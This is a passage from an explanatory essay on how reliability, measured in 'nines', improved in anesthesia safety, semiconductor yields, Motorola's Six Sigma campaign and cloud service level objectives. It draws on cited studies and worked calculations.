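Anesthesiologists changed many things at once. In the mid-1980s, Harvard's hospitals introduced the first standards for basic monitoring. They required a qualified anesthetist to stay with the patient throughout, track the heart's electrical activity and check the patient's breathing. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards and later added two devices to them. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether a breathing tube is in the windpipe or, by mistake, in the esophagus.

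Other changes made errors harder to commit. For example, manufacturers gave each gas its own connector so that nobody could attach a hose to the wrong supply. Anesthesiologists also studied near misses with a method from aviation, analyzed closed malpractice claims, and built mannequin simulators for practicing emergencies. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, founded in 1985, sent a newsletter to every anesthesiologist and nurse anesthetist in the United States. Its research grants cost about $1.5 million over 13 years and led to 159 publications, according to Gaba, who was the foundation's secretary.

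These measures probably don't account for most of the improvement, because deaths due only to anesthesia had already fallen 11-fold in rich countries by the 1970s–80s, largely before the standards existed. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest that better training, drugs, techniques and intensive care may explain the early gains, but they could not test this with their data. The later fall in cardiac arrests fits the spread of monitors better, though drugs and training were improving then too.

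A randomized trial of about 20,000 patients found no reduction in deaths from pulse oximetry. This is weak evidence against oximeters, because the trial was far too small. If half the patients had oximeters and the risks were the same as at Lagasse's hospitals, each group of 10,000 would have about 19 deaths from all causes. Errors by anesthesia staff would contribute to only 4% of those deaths, or fewer than one. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if oximeters prevented nearly three-quarters of all deaths. Detecting a halving of the deaths that involved such errors would take more than a million patients. Gaba wrote in 2000 that no study had yet been large enough to prove that modern monitors improve outcomes.

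Monitors also depend on people using them properly. Gaba notes that even with modern equipment, patients still died or suffered brain damage after breathing tubes went into the esophagus. The British audit found that staff had sometimes ignored capnography and usually made no backup plan for a difficult airway.

### What malpractice premiums show about cost

American anesthesiologists made this effort partly because malpractice insurance became so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s that they risked being unable to buy it. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) traces the foundation and the national standards to this insurance crisis and the safety crisis behind it.

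Joshi (2005) reports that annual malpractice premiums had dropped by more than $10,000 per anesthesiologist by 2005. For someone who gives 1,000 anesthetics a year, that is more than $10 per patient, which could pay for a good deal of monitoring. But premiums are a poor measure of safety, since they also depend on how often patients sue and how much courts award. Lagasse cites research that found no link between legal action and the errors that fellow anesthesiologists identified. Hospitals also had to buy the monitors and train staff to use them, and without knowing those costs, we can't tell whether the lower premiums covered them.

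## How do chip makers bring down defects?

Even a very good factory discards nearly one in ten chips of about a square centimeter, so these chips have one nine of reliability. But a chip that size can contain ten billion transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, and nearly all of them have to work, so each transistor has about eleven nines. Since 1965, adding a nine has taken about 56 years measured per chip, 20 years per square centimeter of silicon, and 6 years per transistor.

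### How a defect kills a chip

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold dozens to thousands of identical chips. Machines build up patterned layers of conducting and insulating material in hundreds of operations. According to Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery's *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (1996), some features were 0.35 micrometers across by the mid-1990s, about 1/300 the width of a human hair. A particle of that size can join two wires that should be separate, or leave a gap in one that should be continuous. Faults in the process can do the same damage, for example when a layer comes out too thin near the edge of the wafer.

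Yield is the share of chips that work, and defect density is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimeter. If defects land at random, a chip of area A has on average AD defects, where D is the defect density. The chance that it has none is

Y = e⁻ᴬᴰ.

This is called the Poisson yield formula. A chip of 1 square centimeter has a yield of 90.5% if D is 0.1 and 99.0% if D is 0.01, so a tenfold cut in defect density adds a nine. Larger chips have lower yields: with D at 0.1, a chip of 5 square centimeters, the size of some AI processors, has a yield of 61%.

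Leachman (2014) points out in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of Berkeley course notes, that the total defect density is the sum of the defect densities from each operation. Engineers can therefore calculate how much yield they would gain by cleaning up any one operation, and how clean each one has to be. If 500 operations together may leave 0.1 fatal defects per square centimeter, each may leave an average of 0.0002, or about one for every seven standard 30-centimeter wafers.

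In practice, defects cluster. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* attributes this to particles from equipment, processes that drift out of control, and problems at the edges of wafers. Clustering raises the yield for a given number of defects, because several defects often hit the same chip and ruin only that one. UMBC's *Economics*, a university lecture on chip testing, gives the example of a wafer with 22 chips, of which 12 work if the defects are scattered and 17 work if they are clustered.

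To correct for clustering, engineers let the defect density vary from place to place. If it follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, the result is the negative binomial formula,

Y = (1 + AD/α)⁻ᵅ,

where a smaller α means more clustering. Above an α of about 10, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

| Average defects per chip (AD) | Yield without clustering | Yield with α = 2 |
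|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 44.4% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The correction matters for large chips and new processes, where each chip has many defects. The US industry adopted the correction in its 1997 technology roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest.

### Finding the causes

Engineers call finding and removing the causes of dead chips "yield learning". In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed five companies in Asia, Europe and the United States and found that all five used much the same methods for it. Inspection machines scan a sample of wafers at several points in production, so engineers can tell which defects have appeared since the last scan. Electrical tests check simple structures that the factory prints in the narrow strips between chips. At the end of the line, testers check the chips themselves and mark the failures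 on a map of the wafer.

Patterns on the map help engineers find the cause of defects. A ring of dead chips sometimes means that a machine is badly calibrated, and a checkerboard points to the equipment that prints the circuit patterns. Engineers look for a machine or recipe that the bad wafers share, and take apart a few dead chips to confirm the cause. They also compare the map with the earlier scans to estimate how often each type of defect kills a chip, and use this to decide what to fix first. Once they have fixed the biggest problems, they can see smaller ones, many of which were there from the start. Edward Adams's data on IBM software implied a similar order, with the most damaging faults tending to show up first.

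Leachman and Berglund measured how quickly the share of failed chips fell in three generations of manufacturing process. Each generation is named after a length in nanometers, originally the size of the smallest features. The table converts their monthly rates of decline into years per nine.

| Generation | Slowest product | Average | Fastest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometers | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
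| 250 nanometers | 9.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 180 nanometers | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The fastest products improved between two and six times as quickly as the slowest, but no company sustained its rate long enough to gain a full nine. Even in mature processes, losses on a chip of half a square centimeter stayed above 10%, counting wafers lost at the final test.

Companies' defect rates also differed widely. On the 180-nanometer process, one company had 0.12 randomly scattered defects per square centimeter and another had 1.44, which is 12 times as many, or a difference of more than one nine. The second company may simply have been at an earlier stage.

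One reason for such differences is that some companies applied the methods more thoroughly than others. Another is that factories tended to concentrate on particles, which inspection machines are good at finding. But in eight of the 11 products for which Leachman gives a breakdown, losses that followed a pattern, such as dead chips along the edge of the wafer or a few very bad batches, were larger than losses from the steady background of random defects.

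Chip makers often say that they learn by producing in volume. TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) argues that every additional chip is a chance to discover where defects occur. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that the fall in costs each time a company's total output doubled averaged 20% over seven generations of memory chips. If defects fell at that rate, b in Duane's law would be 0.32, near the low end of the usual range.

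*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that yields rise because of deliberate work to improve them, not from higher volume alone. It also finds that companies lose some knowledge when they move a new process from the site that developed it to another factory. These findings are compatible with TSMC's view, because a large output produces more evidence about defects, but someone still has to analyze it.

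### Defect density since 1965

Long records of defect density are scarce, but we can estimate it from yields and chip sizes. *Moore’s Law and the race to the bottom* (Hutcheson, 2006) gives typical values of both for the industry's early years. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) gives a recent figure for defect density, measured on TSMC's 7-nanometer process three quarters after volume production began.

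| Year | Basis | Defects per square centimeter | Years per nine since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Typical chip of 3.9 square millimeters, 20% yield | 42 | – |
| 1972 | Typical chip of 10.3 square millimeters, 30% yield | 12 | 13 |
| 2002–03 | Median of 11 products in Leachman and Berglund's survey | 0.75 | 26 |
| 2019 | TSMC's 7-nanometer process | 0.09 | 18 |

The figures in the first three rows come from the Poisson formula, assuming that random defects caused every chip failure. Defect density fell about 460-fold over the full 54 years, an improvement of 2.7 nines.

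The last row probably exaggerates recent progress, because it compares an ordinary product with one from a leading company. The best product in the 2002–03 survey, made on the old 350-nanometer process, already had 0.09 defects per square centimeter. By this measure, the best factories may not have improved in 16 years. But they were making much smaller features by then, so particles that were once harmless could ruin a chip.

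### Starting over with each generation

Chip makers introduce a new generation every two or three years, and each time the defect density jumps. In December 2019, TSMC reported that a small 5-nanometer test chip had an average yield of 80%. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, calculated that this meant 1.27 defects per square centimeter, 14 times the density on the 7-nanometer process. By August 2020, the density on the 5-nanometer process had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.11.

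By these figures, TSMC lost more than a nine when it changed generations and regained almost all of it in about eight months. The recovery probably took longer, because the first figure is an outsider's estimate from a test chip, and the test results may have been some months old when TSMC presented them.

Part of the recovery came from simplifying the process, because each step can create defects. The 5-nanometer generation made much more use of extreme ultraviolet light, which has a short enough wavelength to print fine patterns in one step instead of four or five. Cutress estimates that this reduced the number of masks (the stencils for printing each layer) from 90–95 to 75–80, and that the number would otherwise have risen above 110.

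Leachman found the same restart in the 1990s, when learning was slower. He combined the 2002–03 survey with Berkeley's earlier surveys of chip factories from 1991 to 2000. From the 500-nanometer to the 180-nanometer generation, yields got worse both at the start of production and at maturity. Engineers were learning faster by the end of that period, but not fast enough to make up for lower initial yields and shorter product lives.

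TSMC seems to have reversed this trend, although it no longer gives absolute numbers for its newest processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports on a chart TSMC showed in April 2025. Two quarters before mass production, the 2-nanometer process had fewer defects than the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes had at the same stage. In all four, defect density started high and fell steeply as production grew.

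Engineers have since had unusually good conditions for learning about the 2-nanometer process, which entered volume production in 2025. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports that TSMC is starting up five sections of 2-nanometer factories in a single year. First-year output should be 45% higher than it was for the 3-nanometer generation. *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) adds that customers have completed four times as many designs as they had at the same stage of the 3-nanometer generation. A wider variety of designs helps engineers find problems that a single product would not reveal.

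Meanwhile, TSMC is already working on its next restart. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) gives yields for a memory test chip on two processes:

| Process | Earlier yield | Later yield | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nanometers | Over 50% (April 2023) | Over 80% (April 2024) | 2.5 |
| 1.4 nanometers | Over 80% (April 2026) | Nearly 90% (July 2026) | 0.8 |

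The 1.4-nanometer process won't enter mass production until the second half of 2028, so it is well ahead of where its predecessor was at this stage. The yields are rounded and cover only three months, so the pace of improvement is uncertain. Memory circuits are also highly repetitive, so a good yield on a memory test chip doesn't guarantee a good yield on a processor.

### One nine or eleven?

TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 96 million transistors into a square millimeter, or 9.6 billion into a square centimeter. At 0.09 fatal defects per square centimeter, there is one defect for every 107 billion transistors. That is a reliability of 11.0 nines per transistor, but a one-square-centimeter chip has a yield of 91%, or 1.1 nines. The chip loses about ten nines because all of its roughly ten billion transistors must work, just as a task loses two nines when all 100 of its steps must succeed.

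How fast progress appears also depends on the unit of measurement. In Hutcheson's data, an advanced chip had about 60 components in 1965. If such a chip had the typical yield of 20%, there was one fatal defect for every 37 components.

| Unit | Failure rate in 1965 | Failure rate in 2019 | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 80% | 8.6% | 1.0 | 56 |
| Square centimeter | 42 defects | 0.09 defects | 2.7 | 20 |
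| Transistor | 1 in 37 | 1 in 107 billion | 9.5 | 5.7 |

Most of the gain in reliability per transistor came from making transistors smaller. A smaller transistor is less likely to be hit by a defect, and the number of transistors per square centimeter rose about six-million-fold. That increase accounts for 6.8 of the 9.5 nines gained, and the fall in defect density accounts for the other 2.7. Shrinking transistors would have helped much less if factories had not also become cleaner, because smaller features are easier to damage.

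The reliability buyers experience differs from both the one-nine and eleven-nines figures because manufacturers test chips before selling them and discard the ones that fail (memory chips can also replace some faulty rows with spares). Buyers are affected by the bad chips that pass the tests, which the industry counts in defects per million. Chip makers can tolerate a 10% failure rate in the factory because they find most of the failures before anyone depends on the product.

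### What the nines cost

Much of the cost of running a chip factory stays the same however many of its chips work. Raising the yield from 50% to 90% gives the owner 80% more chips to sell. Going from 90% to 99% gives only 10% more, and going from 99% to 99.9% gives less than 1% more. The second and third nines are therefore worth much less than the first, even if they are no harder to achieve.

Appleyard and colleagues explain that launching a chip early with a decent yield can be more profitable than launching it late with an excellent one, because new chips, especially memory chips, command high prices only briefly. Their example is Motorola, whose PowerPC processor failed to threaten Intel's dominance of desktop computers partly because Motorola could not expand production fast enough.

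The gains from shrinking also explain why companies accept a much higher defect density every few years. Suppose a company moves a 1-square-centimeter chip from TSMC's 7-nanometer process to its 5-nanometer process, which fits 1.84 times as many transistors into the same area. If the whole design shrinks in proportion, the chip takes up 0.54 square centimeters.

| Process | Defects per square centimeter | Yield | Working chips per 100 square centimeters |
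|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nanometers, 2019 | 0.09 | 91% | 91 |
| 5 nanometers, December 2019 | 1.27 | 50% | 92 |
| 5 nanometers, August 2020 | 0.105 | 94% | 174 |

Even with 14 times the defect density, the new process would produce as many working chips per wafer as the old one. Eight months later it would produce almost twice as many. Removing every remaining defect from the 7-nanometer process would have increased output by only 9%. (Real designs shrink less than this, because some parts of a chip are harder to make smaller.)

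For decades, shrinking transistors made them cheaper even though factories and wafers became more expensive. In Hutcheson's figures, the price of a transistor in a memory chip fell from 0.42 cents in 1971 to about 8 billionths of a dollar in 2006, or 31% a year. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes an industry projection for 1999–2014 in which the cost per square centimeter of silicon rose gradually while the cost per transistor fell about 18% a year.

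3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometer generation. Simon-Kucher, a consulting firm, attributes this to several developments, including the enormous investment that new factories now require. Customers still pay for newer generations because their chips are faster and use less power.

The cost of each added nine is hard to isolate because the same factory spending also buys smaller transistors and greater output, but it has almost certainly risen. Moving from 7 to 5 nanometers added only about 0.2 of a nine per transistor once the new process had matured, and nothing per square centimeter. At that rate, a full nine per transistor takes five generations, each with more expensive factories than the last. The cost of a working transistor still fell until the 28-nanometer generation, because the number of transistors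 on each wafer grew faster than the cost of making it.

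## Did manufacturers reach Six Sigma?

In 1987 the electronics company Motorola began a campaign to cut defects to 3.4 per million by 1992, a standard it called Six Sigma. In early 1995 it was still averaging about 30 per million, almost one nine (a tenfold reduction in defects) short of the target. Its progress was nevertheless fast, at roughly three to five years per nine, and some factory teams in the 1980s needed only one to three years.

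### What the sigma stands for

Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the items from a process vary around their average. Suppose a factory cuts metal rods with an average length of 100 millimeters and a sigma of 0.1 millimeters, and a customer accepts anything from 99.6 to 100.4. Each limit is four sigma from the average. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 63 rods per million fall outside the limits. To reach six sigma with the same limits, the factory would need to reduce sigma to 0.067 millimeters, and only two rods per billion would then fall outside them.

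Motorola's figure of 3.4 per million is much higher because the company assumed that the average drifts by as much as 1.5 sigma toward one of the limits. That limit is then only 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 sigma away, and on a bell curve 3.4 items per million lie more than 4.5 sigma above the average. Almost no items fall beyond the other limit, which is then 7.5 sigma away. The figures in the table's column with drift come from *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction* (Weltman and Swink, 2015).

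| Distance to limit | Defects per million without drift | Defects per million with drift | Nines with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 2,700 | 66,811 | 1.2 |
| 4 sigma | 63 | 6,210 | 2.2 |
| 5 sigma | 0.57 | 233 | 3.6 |
| 6 sigma | 0.002 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

Each step up in sigma level adds more nines than the one before. Going from three sigma to four adds one nine, while going from five to six adds 1.8.

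The 1.5-sigma allowance came from Motorola's own factories, where the engineer Bill Smith had seen the average move by about that much from one batch to the next. Motorola then designed its products with limits at four sigma, and Smith noticed that too many defects were getting through. According to the statistics website GIGAcalculator, Smith never presented the allowance as a general rule, but other companies copied his table. Mikel Harry and Richard Schroeder, who promoted Six Sigma to other industries, called the allowance a "fudge factor" in a passage that iSixSigma quotes.

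Later defenders argued that inspectors who measure only four items at a time could easily miss a drift of this size. Control charts, the usual tool for spotting drift, raise an alarm when a sample's average is off by three times the standard deviation of such averages. For samples of four, that is 1.5 sigma, so each sample has an even chance of missing the drift. But at least one of four samples would catch it 94% of the time. Pyzdek, in *Motorola's Six Sigma Program*, therefore considers 3.4 defects per million a very conservative upper limit.

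Six Sigma's allowance for drift is conservative only for a factory that watches its processes closely. In *The Problem With Sigma Levels*, Wheeler (2026) reports drifts of eight or nine sigma among his clients, and one of 30. His more basic objection is that nobody can know the shape of a curve far beyond the data. He fitted three standard curves to the same 250 measurements, and all three matched well. For a limit about six sigma above the average, they predicted 39, 257 and 1,870 defects per million. The highest and lowest predictions differ by 1.7 nines.

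Wheeler's second objection does not apply to a company that counts actual defects, as Motorola did, and then converts the count to a sigma level. But to demonstrate a rate of 3.4 defects per million by counting, the company would need about 880,000 opportunities for a defect with no defects, by the 3/n rule.

### Motorola's record

In 1981 Motorola told every part of the company, including its offices, to improve tenfold in five years. Harrington writes in *Tenfold Improvement* that managers struggled to work out what this meant. Raising the share of good items from 98% to 99.8% looks like an improvement of less than 2%. Motorola decided to measure error rates instead, and the same change cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, which is a tenfold improvement, or one nine. Hewlett-Packard had set a similar goal in 1979, but gave itself until the end of the 1980s. Its president, John Young, thought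 that if he had asked for only a twofold improvement, his staff would have done nothing until 1988.

Motorola's leaders soon decided that gaining one nine every five years was too slow to keep up with competitors. In 1986 they called for a tenfold improvement in two years, a hundredfold improvement in four, and Six Sigma in five, according to Quality Magazine's *Leadership for Manufacturing in the 21st Century*. If the company started at four sigma, the hundredfold improvement would have cut defects to 62 per million, and the company would have had to gain another 1.3 nines in the last year.

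All the results below come from Motorola. The soldering results are from a May 1991 company briefing described in *The ECCO System*, a study of how complex organizations are managed. Knight's January 1995 article, *Motorola*, attributes the company-wide average to a spokeswoman. The last row is a claim in Quality Magazine's *Motorola a Tradition of Quality*.

| Measure | Period | Defects per million | Years per nine |
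|---|---|---|---|
| Soldering defects | 1986–1990 | 6,000 to 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Company average, if it started at four sigma | 1987–1995 | 6,210 to 30 | 3.5 |
| Defects found during production | 1987–1999 | Down 99.7% | 4.8 |

Of the three, only soldering reached Six Sigma. Its pace of improvement is probably exaggerated, because the starting figure of 6,000 was the highest defect rate before 1987, not the average. Most of the drop came in a single year, when the rate fell to 70, and Motorola credited teams that designed products to be easier to manufacture.

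There is little evidence from outside Motorola. The company won one of the first Baldrige Awards, a US national prize for quality, in 1988, but the award is not a measurement of its defect rate. The spokeswoman's figure is probably the most trustworthy of the three because she was admitting that the company had missed its goal.

All such rates also depend on how many chances for error people count. Motorola called these chances "opportunities" and calculated

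defects per million = 1,000,000 × defects per unit / opportunities per unit.

This let the company compare a simple product with a complicated one, or a factory with a billing office. But it also gave staff an easy way to improve their scores. In Harrington's example, an engineer checks a drawing with 100 dimensions, each with an upper and a lower tolerance, which makes 300 opportunities. If every drawing contains one mistake, the error rate is still only 3,333 per million opportunities, or 4.2 sigma. Counting 300 opportunities per drawing instead of one adds 2.5 nines without correcting any mistakes.

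Harrington prefers to judge the whole product, because a customer's phone either works or doesn't. A phone with 1,000 opportunities for a defect and 30 defects per million opportunities would have a 3% chance of at least one defect, so 4.5 nines per opportunity would be only 1.5 nines per phone. If staff start counting more opportunities partway through a campaign, reliability will also appear to improve faster than it did.

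### Defects that halve on schedule

Arthur Schneiderman, a quality consultant, noticed in 1984 that defects can fall at a remarkably steady rate. On a flight home from Japan he was looking at records of soldering defects from Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard. Schneiderman, in *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method*, recalls drawing his own logarithmic graph paper with a ruler and calculator to replot them. The first three years of data fell on a straight line, with defects halving every 3.6 months. He called this interval the half-life. Since a tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings,

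years per nine = 3.32 × half-life in years,

and a half-life of 3.6 months means one year per nine.

The half-life then lengthened to about eight months, or 2.2 years per nine. By that point most of the remaining defects came from the design of the circuit boards, so the production team needed help from the designers. Schneiderman says defects fell more than 10,000-fold over five years, from two per board. But he also says one board in 600 still needed rework, which implies a reduction of only about 1,200-fold. The team took about 1.3 years per nine if the first figure is right, or about 1.6 if the second is.

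Schneiderman later collected nearly 100 cases. His *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?*, in strategy+business, reports that the half-life was constant for each process but longer for complicated ones. The number of people and departments involved affected the half-life nearly three times as much as technical difficulty did. Stata's *Organizational Learning* (1989) puts the usual half-life at six to 12 months, or 1.7 to 3.3 years per nine. Schneiderman chose exemplary cases, so ordinary factories almost certainly improved more slowly.

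A constant half-life follows from the way the teams worked. They listed the causes of defects, fixed the few that did the most damage, and then made a new list. Sterman, Repenning and Kofman (1994), in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs*, express this as

half-life = ln(2) / (I × L),

where I is the share of remaining defects that a team removes in each round and L is the number of rounds per month. A team that removes 10% of defects every six weeks has a half-life of about 10 months and takes nearly three years per nine. A team working on one machine can finish a round quickly and see the result at once. Product development involves many departments and slow experiments, so its half-life is a few years, and a half-life of three years would mean a decade per nine.

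Stata argued that this kind of progress depends on time, not on how much a company has produced. He noted that Japanese car makers had learned faster than American ones despite much less total output. The number of defects available to study may explain why this differs from Duane's law, in which reliability grows with use. A factory that makes a million solder joints a day at 3.4 defects per million still produces about three defects a day for engineers to study. When defects are that plentiful, progress depends mostly on how fast people can trace and fix the causes. Output should matter more once defects become so rare that engineers have to wait for them.

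Stata ran Analog Devices, a US chip maker, and hired Schneiderman to set its improvement targets using half-lives. The company's results, reported by Sterman and colleagues, are a better test than Schneiderman's collection because the targets preceded the results.

| Measure | 1987 | July 1990 | July 1992 | Years per nine, 1987–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per million products shipped | 500 | 50 | 50 | 3 |
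| Orders delivered late | 30% | 4% | 11% | 3.4 |
| Chips that failed in the factory | 74% | 49% | 51% | 17 |

Defects in shipped products fell by exactly one nine in about three years, which is a half-life of 11 months. If they had kept falling at that rate, there would have been about 11 per million by July 1992. Instead they did not fall at all. (The factory's own yield improved much more slowly, even in the good years.)

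The likely cause was a layoff. With better yields and faster production, Analog could make more chips than it could sell. New products could have created more demand, but the company had not become much faster at developing them. A recession in the chip industry made things worse, and in 1990 Analog cut its workforce by nearly 12%, its first layoff. Schneiderman said afterward that people "didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated." The company's executives at the time instead blamed their own lack of visible commitment. Either way, the half-life was constant only while employees kept putting in the same effort.

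### Is quality free?

Joseph Juran, one of the founders of modern quality management, drew a curve of the cost of quality. On this curve, a factory approaching perfection loses less money to scrap, repairs and complaints, but spends more and more on preventing and finding defects. The total cost is lowest short of perfection because the last defects cost the most to remove. Philip Crosby, another leading consultant, replied that quality is free because doing a job properly the first time costs less than fixing it later, so companies should aim for zero defects. Schneiderman also criticized the curve, arguing that perfection need not be infinitely expensive and that the cheapest level of defects could sometimes be zero.

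Schneiderman's half-lives suggest how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a factory loses $10 million a year to defects, and an improvement team that costs $300,000 a year adds a nine every three years. Each nine then costs $900,000.

| Nine added | Cost | Saving per year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $900,000 | $9 million | 5 weeks |
| Second | $900,000 | $900,000 | 1 year |
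| Third | $900,000 | $90,000 | 10 years |
| Fourth | $900,000 | $9,000 | 100 years |

The first two nines save more money than they cost, as Crosby claimed. The fourth is not worth the money unless a defect can do much more harm than it costs the factory. Each nine costs the same but removes only a tenth as many defects as the one before, so the cost of removing each defect rises tenfold with every nine, as Juran's curve shows.

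Companies' own estimates support Crosby. Motorola's *1991 Annual Report* (1991) puts the savings from fewer manufacturing defects at $2.2 billion over five years, including more than $700 million in 1991. But Motorola's entire pre-tax profit that year was $613 million, down from $666 million in 1990. The savings could still be real, since profits might have been far lower without them, but the estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

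Studies of many companies disagree about whether quality management pays. Sterman and colleagues cite a US government study of 20 finalists for the Baldrige Award, which found much better quality but almost no gain in return on assets or sales. They also cite a study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in which companies with quality programs grew no faster and were no more profitable than similar companies without them. But Kolesar's *Partial Quality Management* cites two statistical studies, from 1994 and 1995, that support the view that quality management pays.

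Schneiderman himself later doubted many of the claimed savings. He suspected that hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, never reached companies' profits because an improvement in one process often caused new costs in another. Analog's shares fell from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990, while the number of defective products its customers received fell to a tenth of what it had been.

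## How do cloud services decide how many nines are enough?

Cloud companies usually set a separate reliability target for each service, and they often try not to exceed it by much. Google has typically aimed for four nines (99.99%), because users would barely notice a fifth. The AI services that agents depend on can be much less reliable. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude app and its API, which other companies' programs use to reach its models, were up between 98.8% and 99.5% of the time, or about two nines.

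### Targets, guarantees and error budgets

Engineers call the target a service level objective. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the company's handbook, distinguishes it from a service level agreement, a contract that sets out what the provider owes customers if the service falls short. Providers usually promise less in the contract than they aim for internally. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) gives the example of a service that aims for 99.95% and guarantees 99.9%.

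In another of their examples, a customer pays $10,000 a month and gets back $2,000 if availability drops below 99%, or $5,000 if it drops below 80%. Even if the service were down all month, the provider would keep half the fee. A guarantee therefore shows what the provider will pay for failures, which may be much less than the failures cost the customer.

The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% gives a budget of

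43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

Suppose a faulty update takes the whole service down for 30 minutes. Later in the month, a tenth of requests fail for an hour, which counts as another 6 minutes of downtime. The team has 7.2 minutes left in its budget and can still release new features. If it uses up the rest, Google's practice is to freeze changes until the budget recovers, according to *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017). The only exceptions are urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever exhausted the budget.

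Error budgets help settle a common dispute between developers and reliability engineers. Companies tend to judge developers by how quickly they release features and reliability engineers by how rarely the service breaks, and every release might break it. A shared budget gives developers their own reason to test more carefully when little of it is left. But Google points out that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

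### Does the next nine cost 100 times more?

Google chooses a target by comparing the cost of another nine with the revenue it would bring. Suppose a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same amount. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% means that another 0.09% of requests succeed, which is worth $900, and going from there to 99.999% would be worth $90.

Google's warning that one improvement may cost 100 times as much as the previous one is a rule of thumb based on experience, and the company gives no measurements for it. Osmani's *Service Reliability Mathematics* estimates that each extra nine takes about ten times the engineering effort, which is similar to Ewerlof's estimate. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk by Google engineers, one speaker says costs rise "exponentially" as reliability approaches 100%.

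Google gives a rough cost comparison for two ways of running Bigtable, its system for storing very large amounts of data. One has plenty of spare capacity, and the other has much less. The second is less reliable but might cost as little as 10–50% as much. However, the extra money for the first also pays for faster responses, and Google doesn't say how many nines separate the two.

The exact multiplier may not change the decision much, because each nine is worth a tenth as much as the last. Suppose a service with $1 billion in revenue can go from two nines to three for $100,000. If every nine costs the same, the company should stop at four nines, because the fifth would bring in only $90,000. If each nine costs ten times as much as the last, it should stop at three, because the fourth would cost $1 million and bring in $900,000. It should also stop at three if the multiplier is 100.

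These calculations assume that a failed request loses exactly the revenue from that request. But some customers try again a minute later, which makes the loss smaller, and others leave for a competitor, which makes it larger.

### Why operators stop on purpose

Users often can't tell whether a failure came from the service or from their own connection. Google found that internet providers typically cause between 0.01% and 1% of requests to fail. For a user whose connection fails on 0.1% of requests, improving the service from four nines to five lowers the total failure rate from 0.110% to 0.101%, a gain of 0.04 of a nine. With the best connections, which fail on 0.01% of requests, the gain would be 0.26 of a nine.

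Treynor and colleagues exclude pacemakers and antilock brakes from this argument, since these don't reach their users through an unreliable network. The argument is also weaker for long outages than for scattered errors. A service with 99.9% availability might fail one request in 1,000 all year, or work perfectly except for one outage of nearly nine hours. Users could blame the scattered errors on their own connection, but they would notice the outage.

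Some failures also do far more harm than others. If a fault in an address book might show one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider shutting down the whole service until engineers fixed it. That would be the right decision even though it would lower availability.

Engineers also have to divide their time between reliability and new features. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower availability target than its business products, because YouTube was changing quickly and needed new features more. Some builders of AI data centers have made a similar choice. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that some large sites for training AI models were built quickly with relatively little protection against failures, though newer ones seem to have more. Customers may not notice when training stops, but the lost work can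 be expensive.

Exceeding the target can also cause problems. Chubby is a Google system that helps programs on different computers coordinate, for example by making sure that only one of them changes a file at a time. It failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it, so users saw widespread failures when it did go down. Google responded by having engineers switch Chubby off for a while in any quarter when real failures have not already brought its availability down to the target. This reveals which services depend on it too heavily.

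Ross and Rensin describe the same problem with a set of servers meant only for testing. The support team had one business day to respond to problems, so the servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to look at them. Important services came to rely on them anyway. The owners now block most traffic to these servers for several hours every quarter and help the affected teams move their services elsewhere.

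### One more nine for each dependency

A cloud service usually relies on other services, for example to store data or check passwords. Treynor and colleagues call such a dependency critical if its failure makes the whole service fail. Google's rule is that a critical dependency needs one more nine than the service that relies on it, much as Bell's telephone switches had to be more reliable than a whole call.

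The rule follows from adding up downtime. A service with a 99.99% target may be down for 53 minutes a year. If it has five critical dependencies, each 99.999% available, they cause about 26 minutes of downtime, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. If each dependency were only 99.99% available, together they would cause about 263 minutes, and the service could reach at most 99.95%, or 3.3 nines, even if its own software never failed.

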